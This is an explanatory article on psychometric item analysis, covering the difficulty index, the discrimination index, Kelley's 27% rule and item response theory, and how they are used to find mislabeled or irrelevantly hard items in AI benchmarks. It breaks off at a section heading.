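# Item difficulty and discrimination indices, and how they are used to check why AI benchmark questions are hard

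## What it means for a question to be hard for the right reason

Item analysis is the study of individual test questions using people's answers. Examiners have used it for about a century to decide which questions to keep. It relies mainly on two numbers. The difficulty index is the share of examinees who answer a question correctly, and the discrimination index is the difference in that share between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examinees. Researchers now apply both to benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare AI models, to see whether models fail the same questions as people. They want to know why a question is hard, which they can't learn from a score alone.

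In one invented question, a host and nine guests sit at a round table, and the solver must use eleven clues about the seating to name the guest opposite the host. No single clue is enough. The solver has to make about twenty deductions, and a mistake in one spoils those that follow. In a second invented question, a shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises the new price by 20%, and the solver must choose whether the final price is lower than the original, equal to it or higher. The correct choice is "lower", since 100 falls to 80 and 80 rises to 96, but the question writer fell for the trap and recorded "equal" as the answer.

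Suppose ten models try a seating puzzle and a price question whose recorded answer is wrong. Three models solve the puzzle. Three others get a point on the price question because they make the same mistake as its author. Both questions score 30%, so they look equally hard from that figure alone. But if the other seven models all chose the correct answer to the price question, "lower", correcting the recorded answer would raise its score from 30% to 70% without any change in the models.

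### Items, respondents and the response matrix

Testing specialists call a scored question an item and whoever answers it a respondent, which can be a person or a model. The answer key is the set of answers that the scorer treats as correct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset together with a scoring metric. This definition is useful here because it makes a wrong key a defect of the benchmark itself rather than an accident of grading.

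Everything that follows is based on the response matrix, which has one row per respondent and one column per item. Each cell is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The matrix below shows the results for the ten invented models, with their results on 48 further items combined in the last column.

| Model | Seating item | Price item | Correct on 48 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 45 |
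| B | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| I | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Share correct | 30% | 30% | 63% |

Averaging along a row gives a model's accuracy (46 of 50, or 92%, for model A), and averaging down a column gives the item's difficulty index. Neither average shows which models matched the key on a given item. That matters here because strong models solve the seating item, while only weak models match the key on the price item.

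Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items and looked for items on which stronger models do worse. They compared two real items. One, from the mathematics collection MATH, is hard but has a correct answer key, and success on it rises with a model's general ability. The other, from RewardBench 2, a test for models that judge other models' answers, has a wrong key, and more capable models are less likely to answer it "correctly" according to that key.

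The pattern of which models answer a question correctly is only a clue to why the question is hard. When every model fails, there is no pattern to examine. Such a question may be exactly what a benchmark builder is looking for, or it may be broken.

### True scores, and where item analysis came from

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average that a respondent would get over an unlimited number of attempts at the test. The error is the difference between that average and the score on a particular attempt, caused by things like a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 proposed treating the mean mark of many equally competent judges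 as the true value of a piece of Latin prose. The psychologist Charles Spearman supplied most of the working formulas from 1904 on. The word "true" misleads people because the true score includes the effects of mistakes in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the same point on every attempt, so the loss never averages out. Repeating a benchmark run a hundred times will produce a very stable score that is still affected by the faulty item.

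Item analysis developed alongside this theory but began with a more practical problem. From 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built a scale to identify children who needed special schooling. They tried out many small tasks on children, often only 8 to 15 per age group, and, as Clauser and colleagues recount, kept those that separated children of different ages. In the United States, Edward Thorndike then calculated the proportion of pupils in each grade who answered each question correctly, which is essentially today's difficulty index. In 1925 Louis Thurstone plotted the chance of a correct answer to each item across school grades and got S-shaped curves of varying steepness. All of them judged a question by how people answered it rather than by how hard it looked to its author.

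### Constructs and irrelevant difficulty

To say whether an item is hard for the right reason, we first have to say what the test is supposed to measure, which psychologists call its construct. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) defines a construct as the "abstract skill, attribute, or domain of knowledge being measured". Adding two-digit numbers is a narrow construct, and algebra is a broad one. The same chapter separates reliability, which is consistency from one occasion to the next, from validity, usually called *construct validity*, which is whether the test measures what its makers say it measures. The price item with the bad key can be perfectly reliable without being valid. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies construct validity to language models, where the constructs are often as abstract as "reasoning".

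In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) of the Educational Testing Service described two threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or it can be too broad, so that scores also depend on something else. Messick called one form of the second threat construct-irrelevant difficulty, in which features of the task unrelated to the construct make it harder for some people. Messick's own example is a test of subject knowledge that requires more reading skill than it should. A teaching handout from Kansas State University gives the example of an algebra test about rate, time and distance. If the questions are set in long, complicated passages, a pupil who knows the algebra but reads slowly will score badly, and the teacher will wrongly conclude that the pupil is weak at algebra.

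For an AI benchmark, the clearest measured case is ImageNet, where the construct is object recognition and models have to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels other researchers had already checked by hand. All 66 were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images. Among the 1,833 of these for which the human checkers had reached a decision, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A second, independent relabeling put the share at 69%. Only 11% were the hard cases such a search is meant to find, which are correctly labeled pictures of a single object where no classifier named anything actually in the picture.

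A wrong answer key stretches Messick's term "construct-irrelevant difficulty", which he used for features of a task that handicap a particular group, such as slow readers. A wrong key handicaps the respondents who have the skill being tested. The term still applies, because the wrong key lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to the construct.

Models' failure on an item isn't enough to conclude that the item is probably broken. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which the models' votes converged on an answer other than the key. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of them and found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653, with most of the rest uncertain. So the key was usually right even when models agreed on a different answer. This result differs from Guo's in large part because the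 two sets of failures were collected differently. Neither percentage can be applied to another benchmark, so finding out why an item is hard requires examining that item.

Messick also named the opposite fault, construct-irrelevant easiness, as when an examinee already knows the passage in a reading test. Something similar can happen with a model if benchmark items appear in its training data. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score other models' outputs) that agreed with 78% of the answer keys they had identified as wrong, and so scored points for wrong answers. Similar models agreed with 38%. They could not tell whether the model had been trained on the items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

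What counts as irrelevant difficulty depends on the construct, and people disagree about it. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of "mathematical power". Similarly, if a model fails a diagram problem because it misreads a small label, that difficulty is irrelevant in a test of geometry but legitimate in a test of reasoning from pictures. Statistics can't be used to decide this, so the benchmark's builder has to state the construct, preferably before looking at the results.

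### People's answers, models' answers and the comparison

"This item is hard" can mean hard for people or hard for models, and switching between the two meanings causes a lot of confusion.

Human item statistics come from people's answers. For example, *KCSAT-ML* (2026) attaches official error rates to 339 mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, which roughly half a million people take each year. On 78 of those problems, more than three quarters of examinees answered incorrectly. These error rates exist before any model has seen the problems, so they don't depend on model results.

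Model item statistics use the same arithmetic on a matrix whose rows are models. The 30% in the invented example describes how a particular set of models did, and a different set would give a different number. When people take a test, the share of correct answers likewise depends on who took it. *Module 16 Comparison of CTT and IRT*, a teaching module on test theory, notes that psychometricians long wanted item statistics without this dependence.

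To compare human and model difficulty, researchers check whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together across the same items. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (2024) correlated the share of children who solved each contest problem with the responses of models that read both text and images. The correlation shows how closely the two sets of results are related, not how hard the problems are for either group.

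One measure of difficulty cannot stand in for another. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated item difficulty from models' answers on several datasets and compared the estimates with human-based measures, including experts' ratings of easy, medium and hard. Most datasets showed little or no positive correlation, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, some of the correlations were negative. A "hard" subset chosen by model failure may therefore contain quite different questions from one chosen by human judgment. This does not show that models and examinees fail on different items, because expert ratings are opinions about difficulty, not records of people's answers.

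### The assumption behind the comparison, and the main objection

An item that tests the intended skill should be harder for models when it is harder for people. Suppose an exam tests one skill, and fewer people solve its later items because those items need more of it. A model that uses the same skill should start failing on about the same items. If a model fails on items that nearly everyone solves, the cause is probably something other than a lack of the skill, such as an image it cannot read.

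Examiners already make similar comparisons between groups of people. When two groups of equal ability perform differently on an item, examiners suspect the item and call the effect differential item functioning. Messick described irrelevant difficulty that affects groups unequally as the main cause of such differences. A human-model comparison treats models as another group, but it usually drops the condition of equal ability, which makes it much less precise.

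There is some evidence that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, compared models' answers with three human judgments on each item. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the items that all three judgments missed and 46.8% of those that all three got right, and its solve rate rose steadily with the number of correct judgments. The pattern was less clear in smaller models. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three judgments missed. The researchers reviewed those items by hand and found no single reason why people had missed them. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation for most of them, since the model kept arriving at the keyed answer, and it was apparently just better at the puzzles.

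The main objection to comparing model difficulty with human difficulty is that a model may have the skill being tested and still do badly on different items than people do. People find 7 × 8 easy and 48,317 × 90,562 hard, while a pocket calculator answers both instantly. Its results don't correlate with human difficulty, yet nobody concludes that the exercises were faulty or that the calculator cannot multiply. Long multiplication is hard for people largely because they lose track of digits, which the calculator does not. Human difficulty reflects memory, patience and time pressure as well as the skill, and some of what makes an exam hard for a tired student doesn't affect a model.

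*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues more generally that human tests are calibrated on a defined human population and can lose their validity outside it. On this view, even a good score tells us little about human-like traits in a model, and we should expect item difficulty to differ between models and people. The argument is convincing against interpreting a model's exam result as if it were a student's. It is weaker against comparing difficulty item by item. That comparison can work even if models do not resemble people in general, as long as human difficulty on these items mostly reflects the construct, which may well be true for some exams.

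A low correlation has several possible explanations, and researchers tend to choose the most interesting one. *M3Kang* (2026) found no significant correlation between models and young students on mathematics problems and took this as a sign that the two may rely on "fundamentally different modes of reasoning". That may be true, but a model that reasons much as the children do could produce the same result if it had trouble reading the figures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* borrows a distinction from cognitive science for such cases. Competence is what a system is capable of, and performance is what it manages under the conditions of the test. A strange failure may reflect a deep difference in competence or just a superficial one in performance, and a correlation coefficient measures only performance.

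A high correlation can also mislead. If a class that has just finished a unit on percentages takes the price item with its incorrect key, most pupils will choose "lower" and lose the point. The item will then look hard for both people and models, and it will count as agreement in the comparison.

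## Computing the difficulty index

To compute the difficulty index of an item, divide the number of correct answers by the number of attempts:

p = correct answers / attempts

The result ranges from 0, when nobody answers correctly, to 1, when everybody does. A high difficulty index therefore means an easy item, an interpretation that Guo, Rudner and Talento-Miller (2009), in *Scaling Item Difficulty Estimates from Nonequivalent Groups*, call "very counterintuitive". Some exams instead report the error rate, 1 - p, as with the Korean mathematics problems in *KCSAT-ML*. Anyone who combines figures from several exams has to check which measure each one uses, because confusing the two reverses the sign of a correlation. The University of Texas at Austin's guide *Interpreting Test Results* also calls the index a "p-value", but this is unrelated to the p-value of a significance test.

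### One item worked through

Suppose 200 examinees answer a five-option item and 130 of them choose the correct option. Then p = 130 / 200 = 0.65.

Another 200 examinees from the same population would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's p and the value for the whole population. When each answer scores 0 or 1, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 - p) / n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.034

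Here n is the number of examinees. The range within two standard errors of p is about 0.58 to 0.72, and ranges built this way contain the population's value about 95% of the time. A second item with p = 0.60 on the same exam may therefore be no harder than this one. Halving the standard error requires four times as many examinees.

Some of the 130 were probably lucky. An examinee who picks blindly among five options is right one time in five, so even an item that nobody understands should have a p of about 0.20. The usual correction for guessing subtracts this chance level and rescales the rest, with C as the number of options:

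corrected p = (p - 1/C) / (1 - 1/C) = (0.65 - 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56

By this estimate, about 112 examinees knew the answer and the other 88 guessed, about 18 of them correctly. Dividing by 0.80 also increases the standard error from 0.034 to 0.042.

The correction assumes that every examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. Lord (1974) called that assumption "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*. Many examinees know enough to rule out an option or two. If everyone who didn't know the answer to this item could rule out two of the five options, a third of them would guess correctly, and the share who knew the answer would be 0.48 rather than 0.56.

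Misconceptions have the opposite effect, because a tempting wrong option attracts people who would have done better by guessing at random. The price question with the wrong key had three options and a score of 30%, so its corrected p is -0.05, which is impossible for a share of respondents. A score below chance is a good reason to reread the item. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for fourth and eighth graders, reviews every multiple-choice item that scores below chance, according to *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025).

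If all the items have the same number of options, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation. It matters when a benchmark mixes formats. For example, a true-false item with p = 0.70 looks easier than the five-option item, with p = 0.65, and an item that asks for a written number, with p = 0.60. The corrected values are 0.40, 0.56 and 0.60, which reverses the order. Neither order is certain to be right, given the assumption behind the correction, but if an analyst's conclusion changes between them, it depends on guessing.

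### Blanks, penalties, time limits and partial credit

The word "attempts" in the formula is ambiguous. Suppose 240 examinees received the five-option item. Of these, 200 answered it, 24 skipped it and went on to later items, and 16 ran out of time before reaching it. The same 130 correct answers now give four values of p.

| Treatment of blanks | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all blanks | 130 / 200 | 0.65 |
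| Leave out unreached items, give skipped ones the chance score | (130 + 24 × 0.20) / 224 | 0.60 |
| Leave out unreached items, count skipped ones as wrong | 130 / 224 | 0.58 |
| Count all blanks as wrong | 130 / 240 | 0.54 |

The highest and lowest values differ by about three standard errors, so the treatment of blanks can affect p more than sampling error does. It can also change which items look hardest, because people tend to skip hard items and fail to reach late ones. If every item had the same share of blanks, the treatment would only rescale p.

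TIMSS leaves out all blanks when it calculates item difficulty. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of pupils' attainment, generally follows the second row of the table when it fits its statistical models to multiple-choice items. NCES's *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP* (2008) explains that giving skipped items the chance score works if pupils skip an item only when they could do no better than random guessing. But Frary (2025), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module that first appeared in 1988, reports that examinees who return to items they had skipped are right more often than chance would predict.

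Leaving out unreached items can bias the difficulty index too. Faster test-takers are the ones who reach the end of a test, and if they are also more able, the late items look easier than they are. For a comparison with models, it is reasonable to count skipped items as wrong for both people and models, leave out unreached items, and publish the number of each.

An answer recorded as missing may have been marked on the paper. While scoring its 2025 long-term tests, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, found that some pupils had ticked, crossed or circled the answer ovals instead of filling them in, and its scanners had recorded these answers as missing. NCES's *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses* describes how staff reread the booklets with many missing answers. This cut the missing rate in reading for 13-year-olds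 from 7.3% to 4.7%. Average scores did not change significantly.

Penalties for wrong answers change who leaves a blank. A common rule takes off 1/(C - 1) of a point for each wrong answer, which is a quarter of a point with five options. A blind guesser then gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point the rest of the time, for an average of zero. If all 88 examinees who did not know the answer left the item blank, p would be 1.00 among the 112 who knew it and answered, but 0.56 among all 200. In practice, some examinees who don't know the answer guess and others leave a blank, and the choice doesn't depend only on what they know. Frary notes that some people wrongly believe a guess will lower their score on average, and that others are timid. Some also spend so long deciding whether to guess that they don't finish. An item's p from an exam with penalties therefore partly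 reflects examinees' willingness to take risks, and it isn't directly comparable with p from an exam without them.

Time limits affect late items most. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)* describes the extreme case, a speed test with items that are about equally hard but too many for anyone to finish. If unreached items count as wrong, p falls steadily towards the end of such a test, although the last item is no harder than the first. In contests that place their hardest problems last, difficulty rises with position, so p alone can't separate the effects of the two. Testing programs can check for position effects by giving different examinees the same items in different positions. TIMSS does something similar with blocks of items, to make sure that a block's place in the booklet doesn't substantially affect performance.

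When an item is worth more than one point, p is the average score divided by the maximum score. If 90 of 200 examinees get both points on a two-point problem, 80 get one and 30 get none, they earn 260 of a possible 400 points, so p is again 0.65. But only 45% solved the problem completely. If a benchmark gives models credit only for a complete solution, their results should be compared with the human figure of 0.45. The standard error is 0.025 instead of 0.034, because the formula above applies only to items scored 0 or 1.

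### Whose answers to collect

An item's difficulty index depends on both the item and the group taking it. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* calls the values "extremely dependent on the group for which they are computed". For example, Assessment Systems' *Classical Test Theory* points out that the items on a professional certification exam can all look easy, even on advanced topics, if candidates must have a degree and three years' experience to take it.

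School exams cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose one item has p = 0.50 on an exam for ten-year-olds, and another has p = 0.50 on an exam for sixteen-year-olds. The sixteen-year-olds would almost certainly find the first item easier than the second. A researcher who pools the two exams treats the items as equally hard, so if models do better on the younger children's item, their results seem to conflict with the human results when they may not. The simplest solution is to compare only items that the same group of pupils answered.

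Examiners can also put different groups' results on one scale if the groups have answered some of the same items, called anchor items. Suppose 50% of the younger group and 69% of the older group answer a typical anchor item correctly. Subtracting 0.19 from all the older group's values would put an item with p = 0.10 below zero, so one standard method first converts each p to a z-value, which is the point on a bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The values 0.50 and 0.69 become 0 and about 0.5, so the older group is about half a unit ahead. An item that only the older group answered, with p = 0.95, has a z-value of 1.64. Subtracting half a unit and converting back gives an estimate of 0.87 for the younger group, compared with 0.76 if 0.19 were subtracted directly from p.

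Guo and colleagues tested this method and two others on simulated examinees, in three groups that shared 10 anchor items and had 30 further items each. All three methods worked well, and the least accurate was off by less than 0.03 on average for the weakest and strongest groups. Those groups were fairly close in ability, though, and a gap as wide as that between ten-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds would be a much harder test. If two exams share neither items nor examinees, there is nothing to base an adjustment on.

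Within a single population, the random error in p falls as the number of examinees grows. For an item with p = 0.65, the standard error is 0.11 with 20 examinees, 0.034 with 200 and 0.011 with 2,000. EdTech Books' *Item Statistics and Analysis* gives 100 to 200 respondents as a commonly cited minimum. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory and Their Applications* (Hambleton and Jones, 2025; first printed in 1993) puts the usual requirement at 200 to 500. More examinees reduce only the random error, so a p computed from half a million volunteers is very precise but still describes only people who volunteer.

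This matters because benchmark builders usually use whatever human answers they can get, and three common sources are skewed in different ways. Children who enter an international mathematics contest such as Math Kangaroo have often chosen to take part and probably like mathematics more than their classmates. The p values computed from their answers are therefore likely to be higher than those for a whole school year. This matters little if the items stay in the same order of difficulty, but it makes a claim like "most children can solve this" unsafe.

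The main worry with paid online participants is low effort. If a fifth of them click at random on five-option items, p drops to 0.76 for an item that attentive people solve 90% of the time, but only to 0.28 for one they solve 30% of the time. The gap between the two items shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48, and easy items look harder than they are. Some participants may also look answers up, which raises p most on questions of fact, and adults may have forgotten school material that a fifteen-year-old has just learned. Attention checks help with random clicking but not with forgotten material.

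Answers from top scorers only are the least useful. Most items will have p close to 1, and the differences among them will depend on a few mistakes. Selecting top scorers also pushes up an item's p, because answering that item correctly helps a person get into the top group. In the invented table of ten models, both items have p = 0.30 among all ten, but among the top five the seating item has p = 0.60 and the price item has p = 0.

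Experts' estimates of item difficulty can be too inaccurate to replace a trial with examinees. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar asked four experienced test developers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that wrote the items, to rate questions from a multiple-choice test of written English. In the first three training sessions, each three hours long, their pooled ratings did not reach a correlation of 0.50 with the real statistics when both types of question on the test were combined. After four more sessions, the ratings were still not accurate enough to replace a trial. Experts may do better on mathematics, where Bejar cites earlier evidence that raters can rank items accurately.

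Bejar also mentions that difficulty values from two occasions correlated at only about 0.80. Even other people don't reproduce people's results exactly, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match them perfectly.

### The difficulty that exam designers aim for

If a test is meant to rank people, an item helps only when some of them get it right and others get it wrong. Among 200 examinees, an item with p = 0.50 separates the 100 who answer correctly from the 100 who don't, so it distinguishes 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of people. An item with p = 0.65 distinguishes 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs, and one with p = 0.90 distinguishes 180 × 20 = 3,600. The variance of the item's scores, p(1 - p), is proportional to the number of pairs. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.50 and falls to zero when everyone succeeds or everyone fails.

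Guessing raises the target value of p. On a five-option item, half the examinees know the answer when p is about 0.60, the midpoint between the chance level of 0.20 and a perfect 1.00. The best value is somewhat higher than this midpoint, because lucky guesses make the ranking of examinees less accurate and fewer people guess on an easier item. The psychometrician Frederic Lord calculated target values in 1952, and the University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* reproduces them.

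| Options | Chance level | Midpoint | Lord's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 (true-false) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

University guides differ on these numbers. The University of Texas at Austin also cites Lord's paper and recommends going slightly above the midpoint, but the values it lists are the midpoints themselves. The five-option item with p = 0.65 is therefore a little too easy or a little too hard depending on the guide, but the difference is too small to justify discarding an item.

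The target also depends on what the test is for. In Hambleton and Jones's example, the designers of a scholarship exam choose items that are hard for most people because they need to separate the best candidates from the good ones. A teacher who wants to know whether a class has learned to add fractions can use items that nearly everyone solves. The University of Washington adds that very easy and very hard items are sometimes necessary to cover the syllabus.

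Exam designers who aim for middling difficulty remove the easiest and hardest items, so the p values of exam items reused to test AI may run only from about 0.4 to 0.8. Within this narrow range, sampling error and the treatment of blank answers can easily change how the items rank by difficulty. A weak correlation between p values and model results may then come from the way the exam was put together.

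### The delta scale and item response theory

ETS has long used a different scale for item difficulty, called delta. An item's delta is 13 plus 4 times the z-value of 1 - p, so harder items get higher numbers. An item with p = 0.50 has a delta of 13, and the item with p = 0.65 has a delta of about 11.5. Delta also spreads out the extremes, so a change in p from 0.85 to 0.95 moves delta more than twice as far as a change from 0.50 to 0.60. ETS adjusts deltas for differences in ability between the groups who take different versions of a test. Without that adjustment, delta depends on the population just as p does, and it puts items in the same order of difficulty as p does.

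Item response theory deals with the population more directly. ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* defines it as a theory in which the chance of each score on an item depends on the test taker's ability and a few characteristics of the item. A common version for multiple-choice items is:

P = c + (1 - c) / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with θ, and c is the chance that someone with very little ability answers correctly. A stronger group has a higher proportion of correct answers, p, because its members have higher θ, but the curve relating P to θ stays the same. In principle, b therefore does not depend on which group takes the item.

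The curves also show how a change of population can reverse which of two items is harder. Suppose two items both have b = 0 and no guessing, but one is steep (a = 2) and the other shallow (a = 0.5). People with an ability of -1 solve the steep item 12% of the time and the shallow one 38% of the time. For people with an ability of +1, the figures are 88% and 62%. The steep item is harder than the shallow one for the weaker group but easier for the stronger group, so contestants and ordinary pupils can rank the same two items in opposite orders even if nobody guesses, skips or runs out of time.

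These models need more data and make stronger assumptions. Hambleton and Jones say they generally need more than 500 examinees, and the common ones assume that all the items measure a single ability. An item's values are independent of the group only if the model fits the data.

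## Computing the discrimination index from top and bottom scorers

In the invented table of ten models, the seating item and the price item with the wrong key both have p = 0.30, but they differ in the discrimination index, D, which here is the difficulty index among the three best models minus the difficulty index among the three worst. D is 0.67 for the seating item and -0.67 for the price item. Three models per group are far too few for a real analysis, so the examples below return to the exam with 200 examinees.

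### Two items worked through

The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the examinees by total score.
2. Take the top 27% and the bottom 27%, which here means 54 people in each group.
3. For each item, work out the share of correct answers in each group.
4. Subtract the bottom group's share from the top group's share.

D is 1 if everyone in the top group answers the item correctly and everyone in the bottom group gets it wrong, and -1 if the reverse happens. Examinees often tie for the last spot in a group. The University of Delaware's guide *Item Analysis of Classroom Tests* tells teachers to pick one of the tied students at random. With a computer, an analyst can repeat the random pick several times to see whether D changes noticeably.

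Of the 200 examinees, 130 correctly answered item A, the five-option item from the previous section. Forty-nine of them are in the top group, 22 in the bottom group and 59 in the middle. On item B, 20 people in the top group and 27 in the bottom group chose the keyed answer.

Item A: D = 49/54 - 22/54 = 0.91 - 0.41 = 0.50

Item B: D = 20/54 - 27/54 = 0.37 - 0.50 = -0.13

The standard error of D combines the errors of the two shares, with n as the number of people in each group:

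standard error = √(p_top(1 - p_top) / n + p_bottom(1 - p_bottom) / n)

This gives a standard error of about 0.08 for item A and 0.09 for item B. The range within two standard errors of the index is roughly 0.34 to 0.66 for item A and -0.32 to 0.06 for item B.

These errors are approximate because the formula treats the groups as two separate random samples, but a new set of examinees would also change the score needed to get into the top group. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, notes that D has no established sampling distribution, so it has no exact significance test. For a better estimate, an analyst can draw many random samples from the examinees, form the groups again each time, and see how much D varies.

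### Keeping item A and investigating item B

A test designer would keep item A, because even the low end of its range is well above zero. Item B's range includes zero, so the results from these 200 examinees do not prove that weaker people do better on it. But its estimated D is more than four standard errors below 0.30, so the item is almost certainly not helping to rank people, whether its true D is zero or slightly negative.

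Liu (2008), in *Comparison of Several Popular Discrimination Indices Based on Different Criteria*, lists wrong keys, ambiguous wording and unintended hints among the faults that can lead strong examinees away from the keyed answer. To find out which it is, the designer can start by counting how many people in each group chose each option. Suppose item B has four options and the answers look like this:

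| Option | Top 54 | Bottom 54 | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | -0.09 |
| 2 | 26 | 9 | 0.31 |
| 3 (keyed) | 20 | 27 | -0.13 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | -0.09 |

A wrong option should attract more weak examinees than strong ones, so its difference should be negative. Option 2's difference is 0.31, which would be the item's D if option 2 were the keyed answer. Option 2 may well be correct, but it could also be a wrong answer that only people with some knowledge of the subject find plausible, so the designer has to solve the item again before changing the key.

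Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, says that items with a negative D "contradict the test as a whole" and should be deleted. The University of Delaware guide tells teachers to delete any item with a D below -0.10. But its procedure uses only ten students per group, so one student's answer changes D by 0.10. If students in both groups have a 50% chance of solving an item, its true D is zero, but chance alone will produce a D of -0.20 or lower about a quarter of the time.

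Deleting an item can also waste work. *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination* (Gordon, 1976) describes an experiment at Michigan State University in which writing new items took five times as long as repairing old ones. The repaired items also discriminated better than the new ones, although the pool had only 14 items.

### Kelley's 27% rule

The figure of 27% comes from a 1939 paper by the American psychologist Truman Kelley, who was looking for the best compromise between groups large enough to make D reliable and groups small enough to differ clearly in ability. If we split the 200 examinees in half, someone just above the middle could easily have landed in the lower half on another day. If we take only the top and bottom 20 people, hardly anyone is in the wrong group, but each answer counts for more, so a few careless slips can change D a lot.

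Kelley derived the compromise by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table below applies the same reasoning to 200 examinees and an item on which success rises only slightly with score. It shows the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, the usual unit for how spread out scores are. The last column shows how the gap divided by the error compares with the best possible result.

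| Size of each group | People per group | Gap between group averages | Error compared with 27% groups | Gap divided by error, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3.51 | 1.64 | 87% |
| 20% | 40 | 2.80 | 1.16 | 98% |
| 27% | 54 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 33% | 66 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 89% |

The top and bottom groups should ideally each contain 27% of the test takers, but anything from 20% to 33% is nearly as good, so decades of argument about the exact figure have made little practical difference.

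The optimal group size changes if the scores are not normally distributed. Cureton (1957), in *The upper and lower twenty-seven per cent rule*, showed that it is 33% for a flat distribution, in which every score is equally common. If q is the share of examinees in each group, the gap between the group averages is then proportional to 1 - q, and the error is proportional to 1/√q. The gap divided by the error is therefore proportional to (1 - q)√q, which is largest when q is one third. Cureton also questioned the assumption that scores are equally accurate in both groups. On a multiple-choice test they probably aren't, because people with low scores guess more.

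In *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, Fowler simulated nine distributions, some strongly lopsided. Groups of about 27% worked well for all but the flat one, where the best size was below 25%, not Cureton's 33%. Fowler's explanation is that Cureton worked with the ranking scores themselves, while Fowler compared the groups on a second measure only partly related to those scores. Fowler's approach is closer to item analysis, although the study was about psychological measures in general.

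The best group size also depends on the item. Rogers (1951) found in *Estimation of Item-Criterion Correlation with Minimum Sampling Error*, written for ETS, that it varies with the item's difficulty and its correlation with the total score, and doubted that analysts should use 27% uncritically. Feldt (1963) calculated in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis* that 27% is best only when that correlation is close to zero, and that 20% is best when it is 0.4. When the correlation is strong, almost everyone in a narrow top group answers correctly and almost everyone in a narrow bottom group answers incorrectly, so there is less random variation and smaller groups are enough. But Feldt found that 27% groups remained highly efficient, and recommended no change.

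Two later studies recommend different group sizes because they judged D by different standards. Liu recommends 33%, after comparing groups of 10%, 27%, 33% and 50% using 1,059 students' answers to an English test at a Chinese high school. Metsämuuronen recommends 20%, using simulations based on a Finnish mathematics test with 4,023 test takers. Metsämuuronen notes that Liu seems to have judged D by how closely it matched the correlation between item and total score, but considers that correlation too low and compares D with coefficients that give higher values. Smaller groups generally produce a higher D, so the recommended size depends largely on which coefficient D is supposed to match. Kelley was concerned with precision, which neither argument addresses.

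Studies that test AI models with exam items use different group sizes. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* computed D from the top and bottom 20% of children, and *M3Kang* followed its method. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), which gave students machine-written questions in Portuguese, used 27%. The choice has almost no effect on precision, but it does affect the size of D. For items scored right or wrong, Metsämuuronen found an average D of 0.60 with 20% groups and 0.53 with 27% groups. An item with D = 0.35 in a study using 20% groups may therefore discriminate no better than one with D = 0.30 in a study using 27% groups.

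### The limit that difficulty puts on D

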